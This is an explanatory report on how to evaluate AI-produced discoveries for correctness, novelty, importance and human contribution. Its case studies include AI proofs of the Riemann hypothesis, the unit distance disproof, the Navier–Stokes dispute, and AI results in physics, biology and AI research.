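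An evaluator can guard against both problems by publishing the tasks, the comparison group, the permitted software and the combining rule before anyone sees the results. Otherwise the developer of the invented system could choose "most faculties" and announce Level 4, while a critic could choose the minimum and announce Level 1. The testers should also have no stake in the answer, or should at least disclose their stake and release enough of the results for others to apply a different rule.

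## Checking whether a discovery is the AI's own

A discovery is an AI's original contribution if it is correct, new and important to its field, and if the AI did a stated share of the work. A result can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, a correct proof may repeat a remark from a 1981 paper, or a person may have supplied the main idea for an important new theorem. Mathematics has the best-documented cases, partly because checking a proof doesn't require a laboratory.

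### Correctness

After Lean has checked a proof, someone still has to compare the formal statement with the intended problem. The best evidence that the two agree is that the formal statement matches one other people wrote before the proof existed.

The Riemann hypothesis had such a statement, since Mathlib already contained a definition of it when Alpöge released his proof. The hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of a function that encodes how the prime numbers are spread out lie on a single line. Verifiers used two independent comparison tools to confirm that his theorem matched Mathlib's definition exactly, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden assumption. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm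 Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that verifiers ran several proof checkers on an inert copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

A common failure is a valid proof of the wrong statement. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, on 700 problems by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Aletheia gave 212 answers, and mathematicians could mark 200 of them right or wrong. They found fundamental flaws in 137. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had intended. The remaining 50 relied on a different reading of the problem, often one that made it trivial. Lean would have accepted these 50 if the formal statements had contained the same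 misreadings.

Aletheia was using a model from November 2025, so these error rates are weak evidence about current systems. It is still worth checking whether the AI misread the problem, because a proof based on a misreading can pass every later check of its logic.

### Newness

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs an online database of the problems, replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. "Open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search but had not discovered the solutions itself.

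A problem's official status is therefore weak evidence that a solution is new. Specialists have to search the literature, and searching for the problem's name may not be enough. Feng and colleagues found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had answered one of Aletheia's problems, though the paper's authors apparently hadn't noticed that the problem was one of Erdős's. Another problem was nearly identical to one on a 2012 exam used to choose China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

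Aletheia tried 700 problems and produced 13 meaningful answers. Five of these pointed to solutions already in print, and four rediscovered existing solutions. The other four were new in whole or in part, but none was substantial enough for a research paper. Feng and colleagues call four an upper bound on the number of new answers, since they may have missed earlier work.

When a model rediscovers a known solution, it may have remembered the answer rather than worked it out. Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's reasoning logs to check that it had not copied the four solutions from the literature. But the logs can't show everything a model absorbed during training, and Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something it learned without crediting the source. If a thorough search finds no earlier solution, the model probably didn't memorize a published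 one. It could still have learned from unpublished work, which became an issue in the Navier–Stokes dispute.

Software can do some of the searching for earlier work. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI research agent that worked without human help for 1 hour and 42 minutes, looking for a mathematical record to beat. Its audit step found that its apparent improvement on a record of 215 was a rediscovery of an already public code. Without the audit, the agent would have reported a discovery.

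### The human contribution

People can choose the problem, suggest an approach, throw away bad answers, repair a nearly correct one and write up the result. The best evidence of what they did is the full set of prompts and outputs, including those from failed attempts. Feng and colleagues propose summarizing this record in a short "human–AI interaction card" that lists in order what people asked and what the AI supplied, with a link to the raw text.

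The card for one of their papers shows a person asking for certain constants in arithmetic geometry, in three successive cases, and Aletheia solving each correctly. The card for another shows Aletheia outlining a proof with the crucial ideas and people working out the details. A headline could describe either paper as "AI proves theorem", but people did much more in the second case.

Incomplete disclosure is a warning sign. In February 2026 OpenAI announced likely solutions to six of the ten problems in FirstProof, a set of research problems that mathematicians compiled to test AI. Experts soon found a flaw in one of the six solutions. Feng and colleagues, who work for a competitor, add that OpenAI admitted to human guidance it had not disclosed. An outsider can't tell whether such guidance was only encouragement or included the main idea.

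People also contribute by selecting results. If an AI produces 200 proofs and mathematicians find the one that works, the AI wrote that proof but did not identify it as the one to publish. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, similarly distinguishes automating research tasks from automating scientific judgment.

### Importance

A Lean certificate looks much the same for a landmark theorem and for an exercise. To judge a theorem's importance, an evaluator needs the opinions of specialists, preferably ones with no stake in the AI, and later evidence such as acceptance by a demanding journal or use in other people's work.

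A problem's age is poor evidence that people seriously tried to solve it. Feng and colleagues concluded that many open Erdős problems had stayed open "out of obscurity rather than difficulty". If specialists respond to a solution by saying that nobody had really tried, the solution fails this check, even if the problem is 50 years old.

### Google DeepMind's grades for AI mathematics

Feng and colleagues combine the last two checks in a grade with a letter and a number. The letter describes autonomy:

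- H: people supply the main mathematical content, and the AI's part is minor.
- C: people and the AI both contribute something essential.
- A: the AI produces the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

The number describes the result's significance, regardless of who or what produced it.

| Level | Significance | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty | Suitable for an olympiad or a doctoral student's exercise |
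| 1 | Minor novelty | New, but below the standard of a research paper |
| 2 | Publication grade | Publishable in a reputable research journal |
| 3 | Major advance | Published in one of the top five general mathematics journals |
| 4 | Landmark breakthrough | Of generational importance, like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |

This Level 4 is a grade for a single theorem, and a theorem that people proved without AI could also receive it. It is unrelated to Level 4 on OpenAI's scale or on Google DeepMind's own AGI scale.

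Feng and colleagues graded their best autonomous result, the paper on constants in arithmetic geometry, as A2. They graded two collaborations as C2 and two mainly human papers as H2, and put nothing at Level 3 or 4. Level 2 is deliberately wide and covers most of what professional mathematicians publish, from minor papers to very influential ones. An A2 therefore does not mean that an AI has matched human mathematicians.

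The scheme is useful because importance can't make up for a lack of autonomy, or the reverse. But a result can get an A even if people had to pick it out from many failures. Feng and colleagues gave their Erdős solutions an A although mathematicians had sorted through hundreds of wrong or irrelevant answers to find them. An evaluator should therefore report the number of attempts next to the grade. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly recommends that, for science in general, reliability (how often and how badly a system errs) be treated as separate from autonomy.

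The grades also rely on someone having already checked that the result is correct and new. Feng and colleagues graded their own company's work, though they say any lasting standard should come from mathematicians.

### The unit distance result

The unit distance result of May 2026 is well suited to all four checks because outside mathematicians examined the proof and published their opinions, including reservations. The "Level 4" label came from headlines and commentators and does not appear in OpenAI's announcement.

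Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart in a row give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős did better by shrinking a grid so that one of its most common distances became 1. This gives about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent falls towards zero as *n* grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

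OpenAI's model disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs, for some fixed *δ* above zero and arbitrarily large *n*. It did not give a value for *δ*, but mathematicians soon did.

| Result | Exponent of *n* |
|---|---|
| Erdős's construction (1946) | 1 + *c*/log log *n*, which approaches 1 |
| OpenAI's model (May 2026) | 1 + *δ*, with no value given |
| Outside mathematicians' simplified proof (May 2026) | about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸ |
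| Will Sawin's refinement (May 2026) | 1.014 |
| Upper limit proved by Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter (1984) | 4/3 |

The refinement made a large difference. Ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸ gives twice as many pairs as linear growth only when the number of points, *n*, has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. With the exponent from Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), *n* only has to be about 2 × 10²¹.

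The proof starts from the fact that Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems of increasing degree, a measure of a system's size. At step *f*, the construction gives at most *A*^*f* points and at least about *B*^*f* pairs, where *B* is greater than *A*. The exponent is then at least about log *B*/log *A*, which is above 1 and does not shrink as *f* grows. The difficult part is keeping *A* and *B* fixed throughout, and the model did this with class field towers, infinite sequences of number systems that algebraic number theorists already knew well.

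**Correctness.** Two mathematicians at OpenAI, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, checked the proof first. OpenAI then asked Daniel Litt, an outside mathematician who knew the number theory, and he was soon convinced. Nine outside mathematicians later published their own shorter proof (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*). Their proof is stronger evidence than a referee's approval because they had to rebuild the argument.

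*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version of 14,831 lines and mentions an independent one of about 33,000. Both assume the same two older theorems, so Lean certifies the argument only if those theorems are true. The team behind the shorter version compared both statements with the original publications by hand. Since mathematicians widely use these theorems, the remaining doubt is very small.

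**Newness.** The nine mathematicians treat the disproof as new. Noga Alon, who heard Erdős lecture on the problem several times, believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. An earlier solution is therefore much less likely to have been overlooked than one to an obscure Erdős problem.

The proof's ingredients already existed. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument, and other number theorists had built the kind of towers the proof needs. The new step was to let the degree of the number systems grow without limit. Sawin explains that people could easily miss this step because, for any fixed number system, the natural generalization of Erdős's method gives exactly his old bound, so nothing suggests that changing the system will help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using systems of limited degree and failed.

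Melanie Matchett Wood objected that the model's paper did not properly cite this earlier work. If human authors had left it out, she writes, readers would assume they did not know of it and had found the ideas independently. Readers cannot assume this of a model that is "in some sense 'familiar'" with all of it. Her objection concerns credit for the earlier ideas and does not make the theorem less new.

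**The human contribution.** The model produced the mathematics "in one shot", according to Alon and colleagues, and people then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI (2026) says the model was a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training for mathematics and no added software for searching through proof strategies. The problem came from a collection of Erdős problems that OpenAI's staff had chosen.

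Arul Shankar studied the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. In most of it, the model tried to construct a counterexample. It went quickly through a vast number of ideas until it reached the crucial one, which it then worked out methodically. This supports OpenAI's account that nobody gave the model the approach.

The number of failures is less clear. Wood points out that the result does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI later measured how often its models solved this problem with different amounts of computing, but those measurements don't cover the rest of the collection. On the available evidence, the result deserves an A for autonomy, but the exponent of 1.014 does not, because Sawin derived it after reading the model's proof.

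**Importance.** Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation", though he says he lacks the background to assess it in detail. Tsimerman would accept it for any journal. The *Annals* is one of the five journals that define Level 3 in Google DeepMind's scheme, so these opinions support a provisional A3. As recently as March 2026, Feng and colleagues wrote that they knew of no autonomous result that came close to that standard.

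Bloom was more reserved. He asks whether a proof teaches mathematicians something new about the problem, and here his answer was "a moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory bears on such questions much more than people had suspected. But it introduced none of the powerful new geometric tools that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would probably have needed. Shankar was the most favorable, concluding that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out.

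Some of the reservations are about the proof's difficulty rather than its importance. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* bits to write down and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*. One hint for this proof would be to look for a counterexample, and another would be to try number systems of increasing degree. He guesses that the full list would be fairly short, and much shorter than the list for the proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz of a closely related Erdős conjecture, but he admits that this is speculation.

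Wood likewise believes that the same experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the AI's. But before the AI's proof, nobody had a reason to bring them together. Both remarks are plausible and are a reason not to infer too much about the model's depth. They do not lower the grade, because a short proof does not make a major theorem less important.

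### Independence and the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which is one of the outcomes the official problem allows. Lean confirmed the proof. Its correctness and importance were therefore much less in question than whether the AI had found it independently of OpenAI's staff and other mathematicians.

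OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes what the staff did. On 1 September they set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. For Navier–Stokes, they had some groups try to prove the versions in which the flow stays smooth and others the versions in which it can break down. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the start. Formalizing and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

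By this account the agents supplied the mathematics, which fits an A. But if the agents would have failed without the staff deciding where to concentrate and which results to share, the intervention was essential and the grade should be C. OpenAI could test this by running the same system on the problem statement alone, though that might be costly. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company said solving the problem cost "millions of dollars".

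The dispute over credit concerned other people's work. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach of using an outside force to make the equations break down. Scientific American recounts that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, working with Alpöge and language models, used this approach on 15 August to show that the Euler equations can break down. Rumors about their progress led OpenAI to start its own effort, though OpenAI says it understood only later whose work they concerned.

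Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied that the pair's work had influenced the company's, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. He said that OpenAI had solved the Euler problem in an entirely different way, but the magazine noted that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's.

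An evaluator should separate three kinds of influence. First, OpenAI acknowledges that a rumor prompted it to try the Millennium problems. Second, someone could then have given the agents the two mathematicians' ideas. Dated prompts and logs could settle this, and OpenAI says it offered the pair a view of all its prompts. Third, the model could have learned from the pair's work in training, since they had used OpenAI's products. OpenAI considers this unlikely but "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use helped to improve its models. The prompts can't show whether this happened, and outsiders don't have the training records.

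These facts do not show that OpenAI's system used the pair's unpublished work, but they make the evidence for its independence weaker than for the unit distance result, where nobody has reported a rival with the same idea. Whether or not it did, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa deserve credit for the approach. Axios pointed out that researchers may, as a result, doubt whether they can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

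### Autonomy and the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most important of these results, but it is weaker evidence of what an AI can do alone. Alpöge says he steered the research towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

The approach builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge found a substitute, a long chain of mathematical transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) credits Claude with the chain itself. The difference matters because the idea of using a chain may be a larger contribution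 than calculating its length.

Either way, the result is a C4. It is a C because both sides contributed something essential. Its significance is Level 4 because many theorems in number theory depended on the Riemann hypothesis or a generalization of it, and this proof also covers the generalization for the Dirichlet *L*-functions, an important family of functions.

There is still little evidence about who did what. Alpöge wrote that he was not yet an expert in the parts that Claude had worked out, and that his description of them was based on a machine-written summary that "might make zero sense". Checking the proof in Lean makes it certain that the proof is correct, but doesn't show who came up with it. The dated conversations between Alpöge and Claude would be much better evidence.

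Mathematicians also have more to learn from the proof than whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge released Lean code because a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he intends to simplify and explain the argument. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, said that a correct and *understood* proof would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone", according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The Clay Institute's rules allow time for that understanding by requiring publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers a prize. On 22 November, a day after Lean's community certified the proof, the institute still listed the problem as unsolved.

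## Counting contributions across fields

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that an AI system can take part in a great discovery, but not how often the system succeeds or whether it could do anything similar in biology. An evaluator needs a record of every attempt, including the failures, because a company that announces ten solved problems may have tried eleven or 5,000. The evaluator also needs to know the field of each attempt and which steps people did.

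The record should count each field separately, because success can mean very different things in each. In October 2026 OpenAI published 372 families of mathematical results after its model had tried about 4,000 problems, and physicists reported that GPT-6 Astra had answered 49 of 50 research questions. Pooling the two gives a success rate of 10.4%, which is close to the rate for mathematics alone and is of almost no use to a physicist. The mathematics problems were also unsolved, some for decades, whereas a leading expert could have answered a typical physics question in about a day.

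### The October 2026 mathematics release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families. A family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Families are the better unit because counting manuscripts would count some discoveries several times. The table applies Leech and colleagues' percentages to the 372 families and compares the resulting counts with the number of problems the model tried.

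| What to count | Families | Share of about 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| All published results | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solutions (63%) | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Solutions of special cases (27%) | about 100 | 2.5% |
| Results with a complete Lean certificate (42%) | about 156 | 3.9% |

The strictest count, of full solutions with a complete certificate, can't be calculated from these percentages. It could be as high as about 156, if every certified result is a full solution, or as low as about 19 (0.5% of the problems), if the two groups overlap as little as possible. The true number is probably nearer the top of that range, but an evaluator would have to go through the families to find it.

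By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. The withdrawals barely change the success rate, because even if each one removed a whole family, 369 families would remain, or 9.2% of the problems. But Zvi Mowshowitz notes that all three came from the manuscripts without Lean proofs. Certified and uncertified results should therefore have separate totals.

#### How selection changes the rate

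The 9.3% depends on which problems OpenAI posed. Suppose that 1,000 of the 4,000 problems were fairly approachable and the model solved 30% of them, while it solved only 2.4% of the other 3,000. It would have solved 300 and 72, which again makes 372. By leaving out the harder problems, OpenAI could then have reported a rate of 30% for exactly the same model. (These two groups are invented.)

OpenAI's own figures vary about as much. In September it announced that a model had solved more than 100 open problems, a success rate of 45% according to Leech and colleagues. The difference between OpenAI's figures is much more likely to come from a different set of problems, or a different rule for what counts as solved, than from the model becoming five times worse in a few weeks.

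OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The model may therefore have solved other problems that nobody outside the company has seen. If so, 9.3% is too low an estimate of how often it solves a problem.

The results offer slight evidence of this filter. The release includes solutions to 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank as the most important in mathematics. Even if OpenAI posed all 500, it released solutions to 18% of them, compared with about 8% of the other 3,500 problems (assuming that each of the 90 belongs to a different family). Important problems are not usually easier, so the gap may be there because a company would certainly publish a solution to an important problem but might not bother to publish a minor one.

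A success rate can't be estimated, even roughly, without the number of attempts. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, which the company called a selection. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each result but didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a rumor that the team had tried about 500 problems, which would make the success rate about 2%. If the rumor were true and every attempt cost $2,000, each published result would have cost about $100,000 when all the attempts are counted.

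The same correction applies to October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result, excluding attempts that led to nothing. If those attempts took equally long, OpenAI used about 32 hours for every family it published. That is still very little time for a research result, but a university budgeting for its own search should plan on the larger figure.

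Outsiders can prevent much of this selection by choosing the problems themselves. In the first round of FirstProof, in early 2026, the systems of Google and OpenAI at least partly solved eight of the ten problems between them. Publicly available models, with all the software that amateurs and professionals built around them, solved three, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Ten problems are too few for a precise rate, since eight out of ten is statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. A longer list would give a much better estimate, and stating each problem in Lean before any model tried it would settle what counts as a solution.

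#### What people did

OpenAI supplied the problems, prompted the model to solve each one in full even if it was open, and selected the results. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. By that account, most of the results deserve an A for autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale.

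OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for two of its most famous results. One was the proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a major advance before the full Riemann hypothesis was resolved in November. The other was the proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, an important class of geometric objects. People also edited the zeta paper for readability. An evaluator should not assume that three hours and one prompt were enough for either proof.

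Andrew Sutherland, who checked the axioms behind the Riemann proof, told Scientific American that people should treat claims about single prompts as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. His objection concerns the model's autonomy, which readers can't judge from a Lean certificate but could judge better with the prompts. OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power they used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Engadget reported that OpenAI had withheld the prompts, but Leech and colleagues found them for ten of the results, along with summaries of the model's attempts.

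Meta's mathematical work that autumn should be counted separately from OpenAI's. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark model, used through an ordinary chat window, helped mathematicians write six papers that solved five open problems. Adding these collaborations to OpenAI's total would mix results that people steered with results that a model produced alone.

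Some of the 372 families also depend on others, so they are not 372 independent pieces of evidence. OpenAI's model proved that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions, which is a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. That proof relies on two other new results from the same release. Four other papers cite the paper on the zeta function. An error in a result that others use could therefore invalidate several families at once, so a complete Lean certificate is especially valuable for such a result.

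### Theoretical computer science

The October release includes several problems from theoretical computer science, which overlaps with mathematics. One is the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems even a good approximate answer is very hard to compute. An evaluator can count that proof under either field but should not count it under both.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came later in the month and needs its own entry. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a logic puzzle and a standard hard problem in computer science. A puzzle consists of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies them all. With *n* variables there are 2^*n* choices. Researchers had found much faster methods than trying them all, but the running time of even the best grew like *c*^*n*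 for some constant *c* above 1. The hypothesis was that exponential growth is unavoidable, meaning that for some fixed *δ* above zero, no algorithm can solve every puzzle in fewer than about 2^(*δn*) steps.

OpenAI's AI proved this wrong, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. The new algorithm takes 2^*o*(*n*) steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. For instance, an exponent of *n*/log₂ *n* would be only about 102 for a puzzle with 1,024 variables. (This formula is an illustration, not the algorithm's actual running time.) Such an algorithm can still be far too slow to use, and whether P equals NP remains open.

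The result is important mainly because so many others depended on the hypothesis. Researchers had shown that many problems have no fast algorithm if the hypothesis is true, but those arguments now rest on a false premise. A stronger version of the hypothesis, which other researchers relied on, is also false.

There is unusually good evidence that the refutation is correct. OpenAI released a Lean proof on 26 October, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own proof, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. That was ten days before OpenAI's release, so the model could not have learned the answer from it.

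When two companies' systems reach the same result, it is less likely that either depended on a secret hint from one particular person. Calculating a success rate would also require both companies to disclose which other conjectures they were trying to settle at the time.

### Theoretical physics

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from current research in theoretical physics. They asked experts for problems whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Some experts used unpublished calculations from their notes. More often, experts changed the conditions of a problem they had already solved in a paper, so that the method still worked but the answer was different.

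For example, one problem concerns the Page time in a model of a black hole. It is a four-dimensional version of a problem solved in an earlier paper in five dimensions. A solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations, write a program to solve them, and handle points where the equations break down. This took one of the paper's authors about a day. Two weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer.

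Each agent attempted the whole set once with web search and once without it. Nobody gave hints, and most tasks had a limit of eight hours. The agents' scores were:

| Agent | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

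With web search, Astra's answers cost an average of $2.33 each. It failed only one problem, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. No other agent solved that problem either. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when the experts rechecked them, they found that Astra was right each time and their own solutions had subtle errors.

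Correcting an answer key after seeing the results can favor the system being tested, but that is unlikely here because the answers are long numbers that a system could hardly guess. The single run is a larger limitation. With 50 problems, a score of 49 is consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%, so the small differences between the two columns may be chance. Some experts had also used AI to help solve their problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that an answer leaked into a model's training.

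Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, report lower scores on a different test. In 43 of their problems, a system has to work out what follows when the conditions of a known theory change. Without outside material, the five models they tested solved between 19% and 74% of these. The results do not contradict Astra's 98%, because the models, problems and grading differ. Zhang and colleagues mark the separate parts of each solution, and they found missing arguments and conceptual errors that a comparison of final numbers could overlook.

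Even a perfect score on *TheoPhysEval* would be weak evidence that an agent had reached OpenAI's Level 4. Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, which extends a known result with known techniques. The answers are new, and some might be publishable, but none is a breakthrough. The experts chose a theory, asked an interesting question about it and turned the question into a calculation before an agent saw the problem.

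Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, agents are not good at those earlier steps. When they asked agents for new problems, the agents concentrated on details that a physicist might find uninteresting. Agents were also poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original proved too hard. Chandra and colleagues did not measure this and acknowledge that other researchers may have had different experiences. But they also find that autonomous agents have yet to make a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, as one would expect if choosing the question were the main obstacle.

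The cited physics results include calculations that agents completed alone, one of them by Claude to nine loops. Each additional loop makes the prediction of how particles interact more precise. The October release also includes theorems about quantum matter. These are real contributions to physics, but an evaluator should record them as solved mathematical problems because they required no experiment or new theory of nature.

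### Biology

Biological discoveries are harder to check because a computer can't certify them. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defense against viruses that biologists have turned into a gene-editing tool. If every agent worked the whole time, the search took almost 20,000 agent-hours, or more than two years of continuous work by one agent.

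As of early October, nobody knew what the system does. Its resemblance to CRISPR makes it interesting, but its importance depends heavily on its function. Many enzymes that look like useful ones turn out not to be useful.

Whether the discovery is new is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that he did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

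According to The New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them. If so, the researchers' work did not reach the agents by either route. This is a firmer denial than OpenAI gave in the Navier–Stokes dispute, but it does not answer Mestre's main suggestion, because a biologist who knew roughly where to look could have pointed the agents there without seeing a transcript. The instructions people gave the agents, and the list of other candidates the agents found, would show how much of the search was Claude's.

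If the Copenhagen team did find the system first, Claude could still have found it independently. That would be evidence of ability but not a new contribution to biology, like a correct proof of a theorem that someone else has already proved.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes general-purpose models that design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task for which biologists usually use specialised AI. The aim was to make proteins that bind, or stick, to a chosen target molecule, which is often the first step towards a drug or a diagnostic test. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five targets, and about 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of Nature's reporting.

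That percentage has little in common with the 9.3% in mathematics, though the two figures are close. Specialized models helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test, so part of the result is due to them. Choosing candidates also raises the success rate. In a hypothetical case where a model made 1,000 designs and another program picked the best 100 for testing, 11 successes would be 11% of the proteins tested but 1.1% of the designs. To isolate GPT-6.2's contribution, OpenAI would need to test the specialized models alone on the same targets.

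A rate of 11% can still be very useful, because a laboratory can test many designs and needs only a few that work. But to become a medicine, a protein that binds must also be safe and have the right effect in the body, and most candidate drugs fail to meet those requirements.

### AI research

AI research should be counted as its own field because companies measure it in unusual detail and success there could speed up progress in every other field. OpenAI has published two reports on its staff's use of AI agents, in September and November 2026, under the same main title. In the November report, *Research acceleration*, the company estimates how often agents complete research tasks unaided.

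| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The hours are estimates of how long each task would take a person, because OpenAI did not time people doing the same work. For the similar figures in its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded, and left out cases with uncertain outcomes. Leaving them out makes the agents look better if uncertain cases fail more often than clear ones.

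Success also depends greatly on the type of work. The November report gives three of the figures below, and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds the other two.

| Task | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
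| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

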